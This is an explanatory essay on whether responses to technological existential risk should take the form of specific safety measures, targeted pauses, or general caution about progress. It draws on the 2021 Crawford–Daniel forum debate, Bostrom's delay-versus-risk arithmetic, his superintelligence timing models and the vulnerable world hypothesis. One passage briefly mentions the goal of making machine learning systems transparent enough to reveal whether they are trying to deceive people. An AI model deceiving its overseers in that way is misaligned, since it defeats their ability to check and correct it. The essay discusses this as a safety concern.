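# Specific safety measures and general caution about progress as responses to existential risk from technology

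## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or loses its future in some equally complete and permanent way. This includes civilization surviving but never again being able to become much better than it is. Asteroids pose such a risk, but most people who work on the subject worry more about technology, especially advanced AI and engineered pandemics. People with that worry can address specific dangers, for example by making laboratories safer, or they can become wary of technological progress as a whole. Critics who prize progress mostly accept measures like safer laboratories but say they see no justification for general wariness. Many of the people they criticize reply that they never called for such wariness.

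The criticism is aimed at the extinction-risk community, meaning the researchers, funders and campaigners who prioritize reducing existential risk. Many of them are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good with limited money and time. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, traces that movement to several separate groups from about 2007 to 2009. She says two of them worked on global poverty, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating whether superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

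Their critics belong to the progress movement, also called progress studies, whose members believe that scientific, technological and economic progress is very valuable, fragile and too slow. The movement took off around 2019. Some members became interested because living standards have risen enormously since the Industrial Revolution. Others shared the fear of the investor Peter Thiel and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon that progress has slowed over the past fifty years. Jason Crawford, now one of the movement's main spokesmen, is a former software engineer who founded The Roots of Progress, a blog that later became a nonprofit. He says in Hear This Idea's *Jason Crawford on Progress Studies* that he became interested through the history and at first doubted the slowdown. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he holds that science, technology and industry are good only because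 they promote human well-being.

### The 2021 exchange

Crawford made the charge at the center of this dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in June 2021. The occasion was a post by Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, offered a summary of the two communities that he himself called somewhat cartoonish. ("Longtermist" effective altruists are those who give great weight to the far future.)

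In Daniel's account, both sides agree that the Industrial Revolution mattered hugely for human well-being and that people often overlook this, but they have different fears about the future. The progress movement fears that science and growth are slowing and may stop. Effective altruists worry more that people will mismanage progress than that it will end. They would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb to any list of history's turning points, because that was when humanity first acquired the means to destroy itself. So they want to speed up whatever protects against catastrophe and slow down whatever brings it closer, a policy usually known as differential technology development. Daniel's examples were fairly modest: machine learning systems transparent enough for people to tell whether the systems were trying to deceive them, and better norms for publishing biological research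 that could also help someone do harm.

He thought the two groups were probably closer to each other than to any other popular worldview. But he wrote that effective altruists tend to find progress people too indiscriminately optimistic, while progress people tend to think that the risks aren't real, or that nobody can do much about them except encourage innovation in general.

Crawford called this a good characterization and wrote a companion post. Crawford (2021), in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (XR is short for existential risk), pictured all of humanity in one car on the highway of progress. Both groups think the trip is good, and that faster would be better as long as nobody crashes. The extinction-risk community thinks the car is out of control and wants a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, and maybe a lower speed in the meantime.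 The progress movement thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to speed it up again. It thinks better steering is probably needed too, but comes second. Other passengers yell at the driver to slow down or turn around, and a few try to grab the wheel or sabotage the engine. Crawford wrote that he thought these people were a serious problem and had never heard the extinction-risk community discuss them.

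He asked his readers whether they consider technological progress good or bad by default. He considered it good by default, but wanted people to watch for bad consequences and set up specific projects to deal with specific risks. He accepted that a short moratorium on one area sometimes makes sense while researchers work out the safety issues, and noted that this had happened once or twice in genetics. But when he talked to people in the extinction-risk community, he sometimes got the impression that they wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that all new technology would count as bad until someone justified it in terms of existential risk.

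In the thread under Daniel's post, the anonymous blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies pressed Crawford with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is about one in six. Crawford accepted the figure for the sake of argument but said it missed his point. Every course of action carries some risk, he argued, so the available ones have to be compared with each other. He asked which path would lower the risk, what would be lost by taking it instead of the one the progress movement recommends, and how sure anyone is of those estimates, or even of whether they are positive or negative.

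Crawford wrote that he supported specific safety measures. He called better biosecurity in laboratories "great". On AI safety, he was "a little unclear how we can create safety mechanisms" for something nobody had quite invented yet, but he said anyone with good ideas should go ahead. From the extinction-risk community, though, he mostly heard, or thought he heard, "a kind of generalized fear of progress". He rejected this because he considered progress too obviously valuable and our ability to predict and control future risks too low.

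According to the timestamped copy of the thread, the first reply came 22 minutes later from Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Shah thought there was a fear of progress in specific areas, such as human-level AI and certain kinds of biology, "but not a general one". He favored progress generally and opposed it only where he saw good arguments that a particular line of work could be very risky. He thought the community was primarily advocating specific safety measures, but conceded that there was "at least some amount of 'stop progress' in the mix."

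Shah replied to Crawford's second reason that if people are too weak to control future risks, they may equally be too weak to change the pace of progress, so he didn't see how this could separate the two camps. Crawford answered that raising economic growth by one or two percentage points a year looks far more achievable than preventing an AI catastrophe. Policymakers can draw on history, data and theory about growth, and they can experiment and try again, while an AI catastrophe lies almost wholly in the future and leaves no chance to correct a mistake. Shah was willing to believe that the risk of having worked on entirely the wrong things was ten times greater in AI safety, but not a thousand times. He argued that neither side can experiment on what it cares about most, but that substitutes are easier to find in AI, where a researcher can test an alignment proposal on an existing system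 in hours or weeks. Nobody can do that with the world economy.

Some of Crawford's doubt no longer applies, because alignment researchers now work on technology that exists. By March 2026 Crawford himself was writing on *The Roots of Progress* that AI was going to change the world and had already begun to. His question about how much the risk could be reduced, and at what cost, remains more relevant. In the thread under his companion post, one alignment researcher guessed off the top of his head that the AI safety community as a whole might reduce the risk by about 3 percentage points, but nobody offered a comparable figure for slowing progress in general.

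Crawford based the charge on an impression. He said that he hadn't read Ord's book, only a review of it, and the one proposal he pointed to was Ord's "long reflection", a long period in which humanity would think about its future before making irreversible choices. Later in the companion thread he asked whether any serious person was proposing not to accelerate progress. He described three possible attitudes toward his movement: it does good and deserves resources, it is fine but unimportant, or it does active harm by raising existential risk. He had thought that many people in the extinction-risk community held the third view. According to the replies, most of them held the second. Several commenters argued from priorities rather than danger, saying that money currently does more good against existential risk because so few people work on it.

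At least one commenter defended something closer to what Crawford had heard. He compared the progress movement, which backs technology across the board, to an investor who buys the whole stock index even though some of the holdings may have terrible returns. Anyone who thinks most existential risk comes from emerging technologies has a reason to be choosy, and the commenter called this attitude "technocircumspection". The commenters were a few dozen people answering a friendly critic on their own forum, so we can't infer from the thread what the wider community has asked for.

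### Three responses

The argument is hard to follow partly because people use the same words for quite different proposals. Asking how much each proposal would leave unchanged if it succeeded helps to tell them apart.

A specific safety measure reduces a particular danger while work in the surrounding field continues. Targeted restraint is a pause, ban or slowdown that applies to only one line of research or one technology. General caution means regarding technological progress itself as suspect, and so trying to slow it, or declining to speed it up, in every field. Shah's reply to Crawford is, in effect, that his own community wants specific safety measures plus targeted restraint in a couple of fields, and that Crawford has mistaken this restraint for general caution.

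| Proposal | Who or what stops | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation standards for laboratories that handle pathogens | Nobody; the research goes on in safer rooms | Specific safety measure |
| Alignment research | Nobody; developers go on building AI | Specific safety measure |
| A ban on one kind of experiment, such as making a virus more transmissible | The scientists who do that experiment | Targeted restraint |
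| A pause on frontier AI | Developers of the most capable systems | Targeted restraint |
| Refusing to fund faster science because it would bring dangers closer | Nobody, but all fields lose a possible speed-up | General caution |
| Degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of production and consumption in rich countries | Much of the economy | General caution, in a strong form |

Some of these placements depend on motive. A foundation that turns down a plan for faster science because it fears the results is practicing general caution. If it turns the plan down because the same money would do four times as much good in pandemic prevention, it is only ranking its options, and it might well fund the plan after the better opportunities ran out. An outsider can't tell the two refusals apart, which may explain part of Crawford's impression. Degrowth is hard to place for a different reason, which is that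 most of its supporters worry about resources and the environment, not extinction. They are more like the passengers in Crawford's car who want to turn around than like anyone who answered him on the forum.

People blur the distinction between targeted restraint and general caution more often than any other. In 2024 Crawford told Collier that a desire for differential technology development, without detailed analysis of particular fields, "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress in a field". But a call to halt progress in one field is targeted restraint, even if the reasoning behind it is thin. Journalists blur the distinction too. When the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down", although the proposal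 concerned one technology. Anthropic's call for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, reported in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, also concerned one technology. The same is true of a 2026 statement, reproduced by Jack Clark, in which leaders of AI companies said that society may need "the option to buy time".

In the case of AI, there is some reason to blur the distinction between specific measures and general caution. If AI ends up doing much of the world's research, a pause on frontier AI would delay progress in almost every field, even though it would forbid very little. Such a pause still differs from general caution, because its supporters have a specific danger in mind and could say what would have to change before they lifted it. But the world might lose nearly as many benefits as it would if all technological progress slowed.

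Specific measures can also become restraint. A safety test, for example, works as a ban if no developer can pass it. Crawford drew the line for AI in a 2024 list. He accepted thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, company policies that tie further development to safety conditions, and defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks from any source. He rejected licenses for chips or training runs, and new agencies that would have to approve each system, especially if the agencies required developers to prove it safe.

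Outside AI, he is closer to his opponents than the 2021 charge suggests. He told Hear This Idea that gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, might be "just a clear loss", though he said he had no strong opinion. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his *Manifesto*, he argues that safety is part of progress and doesn't compete with it. He grants that testing delays new drugs, but replies that the goal was always healthy lives, not the speed of new drugs. This is a good defense of specific measures and can justify a short moratorium, but it doesn't support slowing technology in general.

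### What the evidence could settle

Proposals, surveys and grants can show whether the extinction-risk community has in fact asked for general caution, but not whether that caution would be wise. Crawford's first reason, that progress is too obviously valuable, is mostly a matter for ethical argument. Ethical argument can establish how much delay someone with given values should accept for a given reduction in risk, but it can't show that any delay would reduce risk by that much. His second reason depends on foresight. If nobody can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones in advance, restraint can't be targeted, and the only options are to slow everything or slow nothing.

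Economic models address his question about the sign by showing under what conditions faster growth makes long-term survival more or less likely, but they can't show whether the real world meets those conditions. Numerical estimates for biology and AI can indicate the rough size of the gains and losses, but they are only as reliable as the guesses behind them.

The histories of gene technology and nuclear power show the drawbacks of restraint and how long it lasted, but they can't show how many existential catastrophes it prevented, since none has happened. Tests of laboratory safeguards, screening of synthetic DNA orders and AI alignment methods can show whether a specific measure works against the danger it was tested on. Both sides already favor such measures, so a successful test would change few minds about general caution. A failed test might matter more, because people who rely on specific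 measures alone need them to work.

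## Ethical arguments about how much delay is worth

Crawford asked in 2021 what the world would lose by taking a safer path. The answer depends on whose lives count and how long the future is likely to last. Making extinction one percentage point less likely would justify a delay of ten million years on some assumptions and about five months on others.

### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

The best-known argument for patience begins with a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses with each second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, which implies a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second. If future people could live as computer simulations,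 he put the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

Bostrom argued from this that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible total of well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though faster technology seems to matter more than almost anything else. Extinction would prevent far more well-being than delay would, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could cause or prevent last for years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

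The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose that the future lasts T years, all about equally good, and that humanity has a probability P of getting to enjoy it. A delay of d years removes a fraction d/T of the value, and a safety measure raises P by some amount p. The loss and the gain cancel out when

$$(P + p)\left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right) = P, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{pT}{P + p}$$

Since P + p can't exceed 1, the longest delay worth accepting is at least p times T. If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, that minimum is 10 million years. If humanity's chances are only about even, the longest acceptable delay is nearly 20 million years.

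The conclusion needs lives to add up, so that a happy life counts for no less because many other people are happy too. It also needs later welfare to count about as much as earlier welfare. Bostrom wrote that both conditions could be relaxed somewhat, but the second can't be relaxed very far. Someone who discounts future welfare at 1% a year loses about 1% of the future's value with each year of delay, so for that person a one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only about a year. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. In Bostrom's paper it means the cost of delay.)

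This argument sets the longest delay a utilitarian should accept in exchange for safety, but it doesn't show that anyone should slow technology down. She would rather avoid delay, because on Bostrom's figures every second of it loses a great deal of value. If better laboratories would reduce the risk by a percentage point without delaying anything, she would start with them. If slowing all technology would reduce the risk even slightly further, she would want that too, but if it would raise the risk slightly, she would have an equally strong reason to speed everything up. So the case for general caution depends almost entirely on whether general delay makes the world safer, which Bostrom's paper leaves open. One commenter in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, who put overwhelming weight on reducing existential risk, found it "pretty hard to tell" whether faster technology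 would raise or lower that risk. The commenter thought it would reduce natural risks in the long run but have no consistent effect on man-made ones.

The formula also treats waiting as safe. If other catastrophes have a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, and the delayed technology would end that threat, then waiting ten years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, however long the future might be. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed this background danger against the one-time danger of launching a superintelligent system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept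 even more risk.

### Pascal's mugging

After another commenter quoted Bostrom's figure, Crawford asked whether the same logic would make a 0.001% reduction in risk worth a delay of 10,000 years. It would if T is a billion years. Crawford called this a Pascal's mugging.

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of people in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however low you set the probability that he isn't, he can name a number of people so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Most people keep the wallet and conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what. In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Crawford was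 similarly suspicious of anyone who multiplied a one-in-a-million chance by 10^15 future people and treated the result as a billion lives.

He also worried about what people could justify sacrificing by such reasoning. If faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, he wrote, then failing to speed it up should count as a global catastrophe, or close to one. A century is a ten-millionth of a billion years, so by Bostrom's arithmetic a risk reduction of 0.00001 percentage points would outweigh a century's delay. A commenter who accepted the priority of existential risk agreed that another century of poverty would be an outrage, but ranked it lower because humanity had been poor for most of its history without this threatening its survival.

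The most common reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging was that the probabilities aren't tiny. People who put the risk this century at one in six, and think a serious effort could lower it by a few percentage points, are not relying on one-in-a-million chances. Crawford answered that he meant the effect of any particular program, not the total risk. One commenter replied that this would count against most political work too. A single donation to a referendum campaign for science funding and lighter regulation is very unlikely to decide the result, even if the campaign as a whole has a good chance of winning. Another pointed out that the progress movement could make the same kind of argument. If one researcher's work raised world economic growth by an expected 0.0000001%, compounding over centuries could make that work worth billions a year.

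This seems right about alignment research and biosecurity, where people can at least describe how a large effort would have a large effect. It supports general caution less, since nobody in these threads described how slower growth would make the world safer.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gave a different reply in *Help me find the crux*. He wrote that he wouldn't accept a 10-million-year delay for a 0.001% cut in risk, partly because everyone whom advanced technology could have kept alive would die in the meantime. But that delay is a thousand times longer than Crawford's. The formula also rejects it for a billion-year future, and would accept it only if the future lasted about a trillion years, so we can't infer from Shulman's refusal whether he would accept Crawford's trade. Another commenter accepted Crawford's trade "in the abstract" but objected on practical grounds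 that nobody knows what a 0.001% reduction looks like, and that almost anyone asking for a billion dollars could persuade him that their plan had at least a 0.001% chance of working.

The problem may be more with the estimates than with the ethics. This counts against general caution in particular, because nobody can check whether slowing economic growth by half a percentage point has made extinction 0.001% less likely. Specific measures are easier to check, since an inspector can test, for example, whether a laboratory's air filters work.

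Shulman added that Bostrom doesn't base his moral views entirely on total utilitarianism. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a future in which posthuman minds would get more well-being than humans from the same resources. A strict utilitarian would give those minds all the resources, but Bostrom wanted to keep one galaxy, out of millions, for humanity.

Daniel described two ways someone unsure about ethics might reach a compromise like this. If she converts every moral view to a common scale and weights each by how likely she thinks it is, the far future nearly always dominates because so much value is at stake there. She could instead treat the views as parties to a negotiation, in which the view focused on the next few centuries gets some concessions even when it is the weaker party. Someone using the second method can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still refuse to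 give up 10,000 years.

### How long the future will last

Tyler Cowen avoids the extreme trades between delay and safety because he expects a much shorter future. In a Stanford talk that a commenter quoted in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, he guessed that advanced civilization would last "something like another 6, 700 years". With T at 700, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of seven years, and Crawford's 0.001% is worth about two and a half days. According to Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a summary of another of his talks, Cowen accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, but he works with more modest ones. He does not justify the shorter horizon by discounting future people, which he and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against in 1992.

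Cowen's guess is pessimistic. If the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe in each year, given that none has happened yet) were constant, an average of 700 more years would mean about a 13% chance of catastrophe per century. Toby Ord's one in six, if it applied to every century, would give an average of about 550 years. So Cowen could agree with the extinction-risk community about how dangerous this century is, but they differ on whether the danger will pass. If it never does, a civilization that survives this century will probably die in one of the next several, and preventing a catastrophe now gains only a few hundred years. Bostrom's billion years make sense only if humanity can reach a much safer condition and stay there.

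Crawford doesn't share Cowen's time horizon. He wrote that he very much wants civilization to last for millions or billions of years. He argued that a higher growth rate keeps compounding, so its value isn't a fixed number of years gained.

Daniel replied with an example. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about 14 times in 500 years, while one that grows by 3% doubles about 21 times. The seven extra doublings make the faster-growing economy more than a hundred times larger, a difference Daniel compared to that between the world of 1900 and today's. He agreed that this difference would be a really big deal if civilization were going to end after those 500 years.

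But he argued that exponential growth can't continue for more than thousands of years, and perhaps only for hundreds. There is a limit to how much value anyone can produce from a unit of energy. A civilization can't expand faster than light, so the energy within its reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Suppose growth has to stop once the economy is a trillion times its present size. This takes about 1,400 years at 2% annual growth and about 935 years at 3%, a difference of roughly 460 years. If the future lasts a billion years, reaching the limit 460 years sooner is worth about as much as lowering existential risk by one twenty-thousandth of a percentage point.

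Crawford found this much better than the usual complaint that the Earth is finite, but he didn't trust anyone's ability to extrapolate so far. He suggested that people might value arrangements of things more than the things themselves, which would leave room for many more orders of magnitude of growth. He also asked whether people who refuse on moral grounds to discount the far future should at least discount it to account for their own ignorance. Daniel accepted some of this, but he thought the chance that we are so wrong about physics was small enough that relying on it would itself be something like a Pascal's mugging.

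He came to suspect that their real disagreement was about whether enough people can do enough to reduce the risk of extinction. That seems plausible. If the future is long, the growth rate hardly matters except through its effect on risk, so a long future gives no reason to slow growth for its own sake. Even the case for specific measures weakens if the future is short and the danger can't be reduced, because they could save little.

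### Where the next dollar does most good

Most of the people who answered Crawford could explain their priorities without taking a position on any of this. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, told him in *Help me find the crux* that he didn't think anyone was proposing not to accelerate progress. Todd's best guess was that faster technological progress is good on balance, but he thought an extra dollar or an extra year of someone's career did more good when it went to reducing existential risk.

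He based this on how much other people were already doing. The world spent about 2% of its GDP on research and development, and almost nobody was focused on reducing existential risk. Todd said that Ord had roughly suggested a target of 0.1% of GDP, about what the world spends on ice cream, and that this would be around a thousand times the existing level. These figures, all from 2021, imply that the world spent about 20,000 times as much on research and development as on reducing existential risk. When a field is that small, the best projects probably still lack money. As it grows, people fund those first, and each further dollar achieves less. One commenter said he would give all of a pot of millions to reducing existential risk but wouldn't do the same with trillions, and didn't know where in between he would switch.

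Shulman argued that people who care about preventing disaster have much more leverage if they work directly on the most dangerous activities or on prevention, because only a small part of general economic growth goes into either. He thought most work in energy, agriculture and medicine had comparatively small effects on existential risk and should be judged by its ordinary benefits. He saw a good case for delaying the parts of synthetic biology that do most to make mass-casualty weapons possible, because defenses might improve in the meantime. Even there, he wanted efforts to discourage dangerous research to compete for funding with laboratory safety, treaties and law enforcement. For AI, he thought paying for alignment research and better policy was much more effective than a diffuse attempt to slow the technology, which might then be developed elsewhere under worse conditions.

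This argument supports specific measures and, in a few fields, targeted restraint. It doesn't support general caution, because it only makes progress a lower priority than safety for now. According to Shulman, growth projects would become more competitive as spending on risk rose. The argument also applies only to people deciding where to put additional resources. A government that already funds a lot of research can't use it to justify cutting that research, because the argument doesn't imply that research is harmful. It also assumes that spending on existential risk achieves something. A small budget doesn't prove this, since a field can be neglected because nobody knows what to do.

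Todd also allowed for exceptions. He wrote that someone unusually well suited to progress studies might be 10 to 100 times more effective there, which could outweigh the difference between the causes. Shulman thought the best case for putting progress first would combine three preferences: for people alive today over all future generations, for citizens of rich countries over the global poor, and for the next few decades over the next century. Even so, he believed that at existing levels of funding, work on AI and biological risk did more for people now alive than the progress agenda.

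### If only people now alive count

Crawford said he was more interested in actual lives than in potential ones, and wondered whether this was the crux. Philosophers call this kind of view person-affecting. It implies that extinction is bad because of how it affects existing people, and that the absence of people who would otherwise have been born is not a further loss.

Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He wrote that if nobody alive will live to benefit from the settlement of space, sudden extinction would deprive each of the world's roughly six billion people of about 40 years of life. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so avoiding it would no longer take priority over everything else. However, he thought it unwise to put the chance that some living people would survive that long below about 1%, because technological forecasts are so unreliable.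 Anyone who takes that chance seriously has a reason to want speed as well as safety, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing from it.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the same view to AI. He rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He preferred to compare it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since disease, aging and other causes already kill about 170,000 people a day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch gives them medicine that holds their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years of life. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy whenever

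$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

and so whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%.

A second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a price, because Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch (one in 40, which matches an average of 40 years left). That is about three times the share of people who actually die each year now, though the young will face higher rates as they age. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. When the risk is 19%, another year of work lowers it by about two percentage points, and the average person runs about a 2% chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The two cancel out, so that is when the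 model says to launch. Some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* look like this:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
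| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, long waits make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk. Some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions, though. With a discount rate of 3% a year, an initial risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of that risk each year, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

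The gap between Bostrom's two papers comes almost entirely from what a year of delay costs. The same formula covers both, along with Cowen's horizon and the 1% discount rate:

| Assumption | Share of value lost per year of delay | Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in risk | Delay worth accepting for a 0.001-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future of a billion years | One billionth | 10 million years | 10,000 years |
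| A future of 700 years | 1/700 | 7 years | 2.5 days |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 1/100 | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Only people now alive, at Bostrom's assumed death rate, if the technology would end aging | 1/40 | 5 months | 3.5 hours |

The last row applies only to a technology that would vastly lengthen people's lives. Delaying a better battery costs the living much less.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to build a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Safety research speeds up once such a system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system would by default take five years to build, and the risk at the start of those five years is 20%. If people could choose the pace, the best plan would be to build it at once and launch it after a 1.3-year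 pause. Such a pause is targeted restraint, and it is useful only if researchers have specific safety measures to work on during it. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and use up the public's patience, move the work to less cooperative states, or turn into a permanent ban.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He thought the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligent AI, and noted that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit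 wrote that existing people want happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end and that they can understand. He objected that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner schedules the operation without asking the patient about these wishes.

Bostrom replied there that he considers the person-affecting view one part of a more plausible mixture of views, not the correct view by itself, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Another participant cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care little about posterity. A critic answered that climate and nuclear-waste policies cover the coming decades or centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

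The critic's distinction greatly affects the numbers. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. In the model, a 19% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 19% of people. Anyone who thinks the first is worse because nobody would be left already values something beyond the people now alive. How much longer they should be willing to wait depends on how they combine the two concerns, which is Daniel's choice between adding and negotiating.

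Bostrom and Crawford both suggest that they would be more patient if people could expect to live much longer. Crawford wrote in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* that if he and everyone else had indefinite lifespans, he would probably weigh the far future quite differently. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for safer AI would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. On the person-affecting view, faster progress in medicine therefore reduces the harm of slowing AI, but a general slowdown would delay medicine too.

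## Arguments about foreseeing and steering technology

General caution makes sense only if a slower world would also be a safer one. The best-known argument that technological progress as such is dangerous is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. People can't put balls back, so if the urn contains a black one and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

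### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In this scenario, governments could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed scientists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Sooner or later, he thought, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

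His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

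Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis might be true even if technology posed no existential risk. He defined a separate, stronger version for existential catastrophe.

He sorted the possible black balls by how they would cause the damage:

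| Type | Bostrom's example | Why devastation follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home | A few malicious people are enough | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Powerful states gain by attacking | Enforceable agreements between states |
| 2b | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm the world by 15 or 20°C | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | Agreements between states, enforced at home |
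| 0 | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | Even people who cooperate well misjudge the danger and go ahead | More caution by whoever gets there first |

Nuclear weapons research provides a success and a failure of this last kind of foresight. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing to the yield, but it contributed more than the other. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thought it lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and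 not the one about the atmosphere. Slower scientific progress in general might have given someone time to find the mistake, but a closer check of the lithium assumption might also have found it.

Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. No invention has yet done that much damage, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, since most people would survive a disaster of that size and could report it. But nearly all of that record comes from times when inventors had much less destructive power than they have now.

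### Why Bostrom rejects a general halt

He saw four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing human motives, creating extremely effective policing, and creating effective global governance. He had little hope for the first two.

Nick Bostrom made the leading argument that progress is dangerous in itself, but he doesn't think stopping it is the answer. He called giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising" because it would require something close to an end to inventive activity everywhere, which is hardly realistic. If it did happen, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

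General caution usually means slowing down, not stopping. In the simple version of the urn, this only postpones the problem. If one ball in a thousand is black, a civilization that draws ten balls a year will wait an average of 100 years to find a black one, and a civilization that draws five a year will wait 200. The extra century helps the slower civilization only if it becomes better at surviving black balls in the meantime. Bostrom thought this might happen, and that it would be a reason to delay the riskiest technologies. But if the improvement comes from other inventions, such as faster vaccines, a general slowdown delays it as well.

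Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the type 1 danger. Bostrom guessed that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would lower that danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to destroy civilization with a new weapon. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, halving the number of willing people covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. That is 10% of a range of three orders of magnitude and 5% of a range of six.

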